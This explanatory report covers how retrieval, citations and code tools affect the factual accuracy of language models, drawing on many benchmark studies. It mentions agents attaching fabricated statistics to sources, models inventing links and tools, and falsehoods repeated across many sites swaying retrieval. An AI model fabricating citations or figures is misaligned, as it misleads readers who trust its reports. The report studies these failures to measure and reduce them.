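Retrieval prevents most false answers when a page states the answer directly and the software finds that page. It helps less when an answer needs many details from long documents. It can increase false statements when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer, because models decline to answer less often when given related text.

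### From a question to a passage

Before anyone asks a question, a basic retrieval system splits the documents into chunks and uses a small neural network, called an encoder, to turn each chunk into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The system ranks the chunks by how well their vectors match the question's and adds the best few to the context window before the model writes its answer.

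Lewis and colleagues measured the match by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If q(x) is the vector for question x and d(z) the vector for chunk z, the weight of each chunk is

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)).

Suppose the question's vector is (2, 1) and two chunks have the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2). The products add up to 6 and 4, which gives the chunks weights of about 88% and 12%. The system reads each chunk separately alongside the question and averages the results:

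P(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) P(y | x, z), summing over the top-ranked chunks.

If the model would answer "31 cents" with probability 90% after reading the first chunk and 10% after the second, the combined probability is about 80%. A variant averages the probabilities for each token instead of for whole answers, so one answer can draw on several chunks.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a system that used retrieval scored 44.5%, while the best of the much larger models that answered from memory scored 36.6%. In a separate test, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues written by systems with and without retrieval. They found the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the one written without it more factual in 7.1%.

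Later systems usually put all the passages into one context window and skip the averaging. Many current models also write their own search queries, often several in a row. In *CheckRLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a single search often returns too little for a complex question. In their example, the question is when a film's director was born. The model wrongly names Jim Abrahams as the director and then gives the wrong birth date. Correcting the name at the end would leave the date wrong, so their system checks each paragraph of the reasoning trace against retrieved documents before the model continues.

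### Where the errors come from

In an invented example, the software finds a passage containing the answer for 80% of questions. With such a passage, the model answers correctly 95% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. Without one, it answers correctly 15% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time and declines to answer 25% of the time.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage found (80% of questions) | 76% | 4% | 0% |
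| Passage missing (20% of questions) | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| All questions | 79% | 16% | 5% |

Three quarters of the errors come from missing passages, so if the model read every retrieved passage perfectly, the share of wrong answers would only fall from 16% to 12%. Finding the passage for 90% of questions would lower it to 10.5% and raise right answers to 87%. Getting the model instead to decline half of the questions it now gets wrong without a passage would lower the share of wrong answers to 10% but add no right answers.

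### Passages that fall short

A passage can be on the right topic and still not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error means a missing web page is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

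*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Under this definition, a program can judge the passages without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

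On Musique, a set of questions that each combine two to four facts, the supplied text was insufficient 55.4% of the time. Across three datasets, raising the limit on supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens only modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient text, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

Models declined fewer questions once they had passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that drop is desirable, because the passages supplied answers that the models lacked. Gemma, a smaller open model, shows the clearest sign of harm. According to Rashtchian and Juan, it answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient passages. Questions with insufficient passages may be harder on average, but that is unlikely to explain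 a rise of this size.

A rule that made models decline whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would also lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Often the model had learned the answer, or the part missing from the text, in training, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. They then combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Training models on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

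### Misread passages and conflicting knowledge

When the models that Joren and colleagues tested failed despite having enough text to answer the question, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Some failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic a question needed. Earlier studies that Joren and colleagues cite found that models also overlook answers buried in long inputs.

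Newer models still make errors of this kind. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of Google benchmarks, includes a test that gives the model a document and checks whether its long answer relies only on that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models with 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Poor searching can't explain these failures because the test supplies the document.

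Retrieved text sometimes contradicts what the model learned in training, and the text is often more accurate. For example, the United States raised the number of food allergens that require labels from eight to nine when it added sesame in 2023, so a model that learned the older figure should follow the newer page. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, which found models highly receptive to coherent evidence that contradicted their stored knowledge. It also cites a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues, in which models preferred information backed by institutions, but repetition by less credible sources could reverse that preference. This makes retrieval vulnerable to anyone who can publish the same falsehood on many sites.

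### False sources and missing corrections

NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began to search the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), which reposts NewsGuard's account.

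If the remaining answers were all sound, the share of sound answers rose from 51% to 65%, even though false answers almost doubled. False claims also rose from about 26% to 35% of the questions the chatbots answered, so the drop in refusals doesn't fully explain the increase. NewsGuard also blames false stories that influence operations have planted on the web. The comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because the models and the news both changed during the year.

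Results varied widely between products. Euronews (2025) reports failure rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. The rate of false claims from Perplexity, a product designed around web search, rose from zero in 2024 to 46%.

Many users would otherwise use an ordinary search engine, which may serve them worse. In 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims.

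Search also can't find a correction that nobody has written yet. From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to debunk, then asked again after publishing its fact checks. Of the 39 major errors it listed over five months, 33 came before publication and six after. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, but corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Other corrections were less successful. Grok withdrew a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. One Gemini model supported a false claim about King Charles with links to fake news articles.

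Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so these counts can't be turned into error rates. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer interface, and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact checks could have helped. OpenAI said the trial didn't reflect ordinary ChatGPT use, and that giving the models links to posts instead of the images themselves mattered for interpreting the results.

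A true source can also mislead if it applies to a different case, as the household tariff would have in the heater example. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some models presented outdated information as current, or one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four.

Better sources don't guarantee better answers. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a test on news and politics, Claude had the highest average source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with about 9% of ChatGPT's. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that web search improved models' verdicts on claims more than reasoning did, but inconsistently. The models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of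 a possible 1 from memory alone.

### What a citation does by itself

The mere presence of a citation may also affect a model's response. Khurana and colleagues tested this with 220,564 prompts that paired true and false claims with real and invented citations. Each citation gave only an author, a publication and a year. They ran seven models, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts, and used another model to judge the responses.

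Invented citations made every model more likely to get true claims wrong, typically by denying them. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from 17.6% without a citation to 37.3% with an invented one. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 32.1% to 47.1%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose only from 13.0% to 16.3%. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. Naming a more prestigious journal made no consistent difference.

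The results fit poorly with the researchers' description of this as deference to authority. A model that deferred to citations should accept more true claims, but the models accepted fewer. When an invented citation was present, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini rejected more true and false claims alike, so they made fewer errors on the false ones. That looks more like the opposite of deference. Only the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims.

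The prompts also contained no passage from the cited work, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat sources they can read. *Trust, but Don't Verify* is better evidence that models trust sources too much. It found that spurious figures in a source swayed models about as much as a plausible method did.

### Short facts and long answers

Search nearly eliminates false answers to short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have one short, undisputed answer. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

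The FACTS benchmarks suggest that search helps most where a model's memory is weakest. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | Questions answered from memory | Questions answered with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

The scores in the two columns come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. Google also chose the memory questions because they were hard for a group of open models. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models was about 61 points from memory and only 24 with search. By March 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both tests, with 78.93% from memory and 85.56% with search.

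Longer answers to specialised questions are much less reliable. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial legal research tools. Each conversation has three turns, with another model asking the two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

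An automated judge then picks out individual claims, and looks up and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or doesn't support what the model wrote. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field except programming, and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, the judge instead flags a whole answer if it contains an invented package, function or installation command. The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models tested both with and without search.

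| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | GPT-5.2, reasoning on, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate of false statements, but it did little for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Claude on programming, where the rates rose slightly. These models date from late 2025, so the best current ones may do better.

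The 30% rate on HalluHard looks high beside 95.1% on SimpleQA mainly because the two tests count different things as errors. A SimpleQA answer only has to be correct, but a HalluHard claim also needs a source that supports it, so a true claim with the wrong reference counts as a hallucination. Without search, a model has to produce its references from memory, so the fall from 60% to 30% partly reflects better referencing and doesn't mean that false statements halved. Answer length explains less of the difference between the two tests, because outside programming HalluHard counts individual claims, not whole answers.

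The answers are also harder to look up. A short fact may appear on many web pages, but the details of a medical guideline or a little-known paper may appear only in that document. Errors also carry over between turns, since the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. The judge also makes some errors. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

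In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented papers and artworks and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because they had learned a little about the real works. A model that searches only when it would otherwise decline to answer would therefore miss many of the cases where it most needs to search.

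Search was better at fixing references than at making the models' claims match their sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source didn't support only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Much of this difference is probably because Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. The researchers point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results.

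## Do the cited sources support the claims?

When current models search the web and cite what they find, most of the links work and most lead to a page on the right topic, but the page supports the claim much less often. In a comparison of 14 models, the best model's sources supported only 77% of its cited claims.

Retrieval makes a language model's output easier to check mainly by adding citations, which let readers compare a claim with its source. A citation helps only if the linked page contains the fact and someone reads the page to check.

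### Three tests for a citation

A citation's source must exist, be on topic and support the claim. Suppose an answer states that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors and links to a shipping report. The link works and the report covers Indian sailors, but it puts their share at 10–12%. A reader who only glances at the page would not notice the error.

The two figures come from a real case in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had just published. A BBC Hindi article gave the 7% figure, but the chatbot's search found English-language reports with a higher figure, which it gave as its answer. Those reports supported the answer, but it was wrong for the question.

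How often a chatbot cites sources does not reliably indicate how accurate it is. In the same test, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, but ranked third in accuracy. GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% of responses and ranked fifth.

### Links that lead nowhere

Early AI search tools often failed to identify sources correctly. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported a test of eight tools in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers gave each tool 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search could find the source of every excerpt within the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages.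 The test has limits because the researchers ran each query only once and few people use chatbots to identify quotations.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten somewhat later models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Between 3% and 13% of links had no archived copy and so probably never existed, although the archive also misses some real pages.

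None of the broken links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. But about two thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's Deep Research had once worked, so its search index was probably out of date.

Rao and colleagues also built a small program that tests whether a link opens and whether the archive has a copy. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions and replace any links that failed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate breakdown, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links still counted as probably invented, so the 0.6% figure may be too low. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

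This method fixes only dead links. A model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live page on the same topic, even if the new page doesn't support the claim.

### Working links, unsupported claims

In a 2025 study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers and major accuracy problems in a fifth. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)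 still cited these results in July 2026, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied all three tests to newer models. The study used 130 research questions and had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. Software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their citations and opened the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the topic of the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

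| Model | Links that opened | Sources on the topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of sources were relevant, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the models' claims. The three open-weight models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

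Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, which is misleading. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. As on HalluHard, a true statement with the wrong link therefore counts as a failure.

Some of the failures may come from the evaluation method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph could lose marks for earlier sentences even if the citation supports the one it follows. The relevance judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't state whether the support judge had the same limit. If it did, any claim supported only by text further down the page would have counted as unsupported.

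The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't name the judge or report how often it agreed with people. Each model also seems to have answered 30 questions, not 130, because every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth. The researchers work at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that might benefit if companies believed that AI output needs more checking, though it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

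These weaknesses make the exact percentages and the ranking of models uncertain. They are less likely to explain the whole gap between relevance and support, because HalluHard used a different judge that also read PDFs and still found far more unsupported content than faulty references.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two models could make before finishing a report. The table gives the share of claims that the sources supported.

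| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More than 92% of the sources stayed on topic at every depth. The researchers conclude that the models had too much information to combine accurately. This fits what Suzgun and colleagues found for short questions, where a chatbot rarely has to combine many pages. In their test, only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right source, while more than 70% came from finding the wrong source or nothing useful.

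Other explanations are possible. A model that searches more may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. It may also put more sentences before each citation, and the software would then check all of them against the same page. Requiring reports to have the same length and cover the same points would help separate these effects.

The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims each figure is based on, and the results for two tool calls could come from as few as 14 claims for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude. GPT-5.4's decline is less convincing than Claude's steadier one because most of it came in two sudden drops, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150, with little change in between.

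Even if the decline is real, a deeper search may be useful. A report with ten claims might have eight that are supported (80%) and two that aren't, while a report with a hundred claims might have 58 that are supported (58%) and 42 that aren't. The longer report contains more usable information but takes far more work to check.

### Why audits disagree

Published figures for citation quality vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a source. It gives one citation each for six of them, and five of those citations support their claims. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is 5/6 or 83%. Citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation, is 5/10 or 50%, because the four uncited claims also count as failures.

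In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured precision and recall on the same reports. They ran AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia, on 50 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks that Onweller and colleagues also drew on. Precision was 87.6% and recall was 64.5%, so the agent would look more reliable if only precision were reported.

Audits also differ in where the judge gets the source. Onweller and colleagues reopened each link after the model had finished, so a paywall or a changed page could cause a good citation to be judged bad. Hirsch and colleagues used the text that the agent had retrieved, which avoids penalising the agent for such problems, but a reader who clicks the link will still run into them.

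### Where the errors enter

AI-Q divides its work among several agents. One searches the web, copies passages and writes summaries. Another turns these into notes with citations, and a coordinator writes the final report. At each handover, a claim can change or lose its citation.

To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues check a faulty sentence in the final report against everything the coordinator received. If that material doesn't support the sentence, the coordinator invented something. If it does, the coordinator may still have relied on uncited material or dropped a citation it should have kept. If the coordinator did neither, the researchers repeat the test on the agent that supplied the material, and continue until they find an error or reach the original page. A language model runs these tests, and its verdicts matched human annotators' on 76% of 50 sentences.

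The coordinator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of all the errors were inventions, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. But when the researchers sampled each agent's output separately, they found errors in 30.9% of the coordinator's sentences and 70.8% of the note-writing agent's. The results differ partly because many notes never reach the report. The tracing also starts with the coordinator and stops at the first error, so it can miss one that an earlier agent introduced in the same sentence.

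Systems fail in different ways. In TrajectoryKit, which uses the small model gpt-oss-20b for every agent, invented information accounted for 95% of the errors. The coordinator often attached a precise but fabricated statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

The passages AI-Q copied word for word were much more reliable than its notes, with problems in only 3.8% of them. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the coordinator these passages instead of the notes, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no clear change in report quality. Telling the coordinator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The gains in recall are uncertain because each score has a standard error of three to four points.

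### What it costs to check

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Checking can also be slow. The graduate students who annotated sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence. At that rate, checking a report with 40 claims would take nearly seven hours. Checking one fact against one page should usually be quicker, though, because the students had to compare each sentence with everything an agent had received and classify any error.

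A reader can save time by checking a few claims at random. If sources support 77% of the claims in a long report, five checks have about a 73% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.77⁵). This gives some idea of how far to trust the report, but it doesn't show which unchecked claims are unsupported.

Exact quotations and links to a particular passage make each claim easier to check, because the reader can go straight to the relevant sentence instead of searching a long page. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, already returns the character position of the supporting text in the source document. Models sometimes invent quotations, but ordinary software can check whether a quotation appears on the page.

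Someone still has to judge whether the quoted words support the claim, and a short passage can leave out the context needed to tell. For example, an exact quotation of "31 cents" from the tariff page doesn't show whether that is the business or the household rate.

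## What do calculators and code execution add?

Calculators and code interpreters remove most arithmetic errors, and they let a model carry out procedures that would take too long to write out. They can't correct a wrong equation or input. Models with a code interpreter sometimes use code to search for an answer instead of giving an argument for it, and some models make up tools they don't have.

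### From request to result

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call five tools, including a calculator, while writing text. Suppose the model is writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test and needs the percentage. It writes an opening marker, the word "Calculator", the input "400 / 1400" and an arrow. At the arrow, ordinary software pauses the model, does the division and inserts the result, 0.29. The model then continues its sentence with "29%". A code interpreter works similarly, but the model writes a whole program and gets back whatever the program prints.

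The model still has to choose the tool, write the input and interpret the output. In an invented example, a jacket costs €68 after a 15% discount, and a customer asks for the original price. The model tries to add the 15% back by sending the calculator 68 × 1.15. The calculator correctly returns 78.20, but this is the wrong answer because the discount was 15% of the original price, not of €68. The right calculation is 68 / 0.85, which gives €80.

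The calculator could not detect this mistake, but the call makes it easier to find. A reader who sees "68 × 1.15" can question the formula without redoing the arithmetic. A second call would also expose the error, because 15% off €78.20 is €66.47, not €68.

Tools can return wrong results too. Toolformer's question-answering tool was itself a language model, and its calculator rounded everything to two decimal places.

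### Handing over the arithmetic

In November 2022, two groups published nearly the same idea within days of each other. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, solve word problems by writing short Python programs, which ordinary software then ran. For a problem in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores each number under a descriptive name, multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. GSM8K is a set of school-level problems, and GSM-Hard is the same set with one number in each question replaced by a random number of up to seven digits.

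| Task | Direct answer | Written steps | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Counting objects in a list | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

Large numbers reduce accuracy far more when the model works through a problem in words than when it writes a program for an interpreter to run. Gao and colleagues compared 25 written solutions with the solutions to large-number versions of the same problems. In 16 pairs, the wording was nearly identical, so the model had usually set up the problem the same way and then got the arithmetic wrong. When Codex had to predict the output of its own programs instead of running them, it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems, so the gain came mainly from running the code.

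Newer models are much better at predicting what a program will do. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) found that four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, predicted the results of short programs with 85% to 98% accuracy. Giving the models a tool corrected 58% of their remaining computation errors.

The other 2022 paper, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues), reported an average gain of about 12% over written steps. The gains were largest on financial questions, where numbers often run into the millions. On one such set, FinQA, Codex's score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. On GSM8K, programs raised Codex's score from 63.1% to 71.6%, while using a calculator only to correct the equations in written steps raised it to 65.4%.

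Chen and colleagues also examined 198 cases where a program's answer to a numerical question about financial tables and text was marked wrong. In 47% of them, the program used a wrong value, such as a figure from the wrong row. In 33% its logic was wrong, as with the jacket, and in 15% both were wrong. The other 5% turned out to be correct. Most of the remaining errors were therefore in reading the question and its documents, a step that doesn't involve the interpreter.

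Toolformer, published in February 2023, addressed a different problem: how a model can learn when to call a tool. The researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, propose calls at many points in ordinary web text. They ran every call and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error when it sees the call and its result, and L⁻ the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. They kept a call if

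L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold they chose for each tool. They then trained GPT-J on the text with the useful calls added. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, it beat the best version without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points, and also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. It consulted the question-answering tool for 98.1% of these statements, so this gain came from added information and not from better calculation.

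### What fits in a token budget

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that can write enough steps can imitate any computer, so in theory a code interpreter adds little to what a model could compute with unlimited text. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) instead consider what a model can solve within a limit of B tokens.

One analysis treats all solutions that use the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within a fixed token budget, which covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. Every strategy that is feasible without a tool is also feasible with one, because the model can leave the tool unused, but some strategies are feasible only with a tool. For example, a program that checks ten million numbers needs only a short loop of perhaps thirty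 tokens, while writing out the checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million. Whatever the budget, there is some problem size at which the program fits and the written version doesn't. This is why models could write a program for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi but couldn't list the moves.

Feasibility in the theorem depends on the number of tokens, not computing time, so a search that would run for centuries still counts as feasible. The theorem also covers only what a model could write, not whether it will choose a good strategy.

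Lin and Xu tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B to use Python and giving it 512 very hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. Problems that only the model with Python solved made up 15.4% of the set, while those that only the text-only model solved made up 1.8%. The model with Python was also about nine points ahead on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to computation. On those problems, it often used short programs to test a conjecture before trying to prove it.

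The tool may not account for all of the improvement, because the version with Python had extra reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, while the text-only version in this comparison was the original Qwen3-8B. Also, one success in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer.

### Tool-induced myopia

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examined how being able to run code affects the rest of a model's solution. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python to be helpful but not sufficient. They gave 1,000 of these to seven models, with and without a Python interpreter.

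For solutions with a correct final answer, GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. It also compared each model's two solutions to a problem and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors. The table's figures are all percentages.

| Model | Correct, without tool | Correct, with tool | Steps missing, without tool | Steps missing, with tool | Tool solution preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
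| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |

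On average, the tool made answers more accurate, but solutions left out slightly more of the reference steps. Arithmetic errors became rarer, while faulty logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, meaning the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The often-quoted gain of 19.3 points is for o4-mini alone. Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5 points, and the other five models gained only 1.3 on average. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 were also the only models for which GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the tool to those written without it, though the margin for o4-mini was tiny. This does not fit well with the claim that reasoning consistently deteriorates.

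The measures have weaknesses too. GPT-5 selected the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models tested. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference loses marks for missing steps, which may help explain why even the solutions without a tool missed 46% of the reference's steps. The tool may also have let models solve harder problems, where they would probably skip more steps anyway.

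The researchers then read ten solutions from each model that had done badly on their other measures, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because of how they picked the solutions, this figure doesn't show how common the problem is overall.

### When a search replaces a proof

One of their examples is the problem of finding every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried all the pairings for each starting number up to some limit. The program found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini concluded that these were probably the only ones. The answer is correct, but the search alone can't rule out a set beyond the limit.

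Algebra can limit how many starting numbers the program has to check. If the set starts at n, the two products that add up to the third total at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. The program can then complete the proof by checking the six remaining starting numbers.

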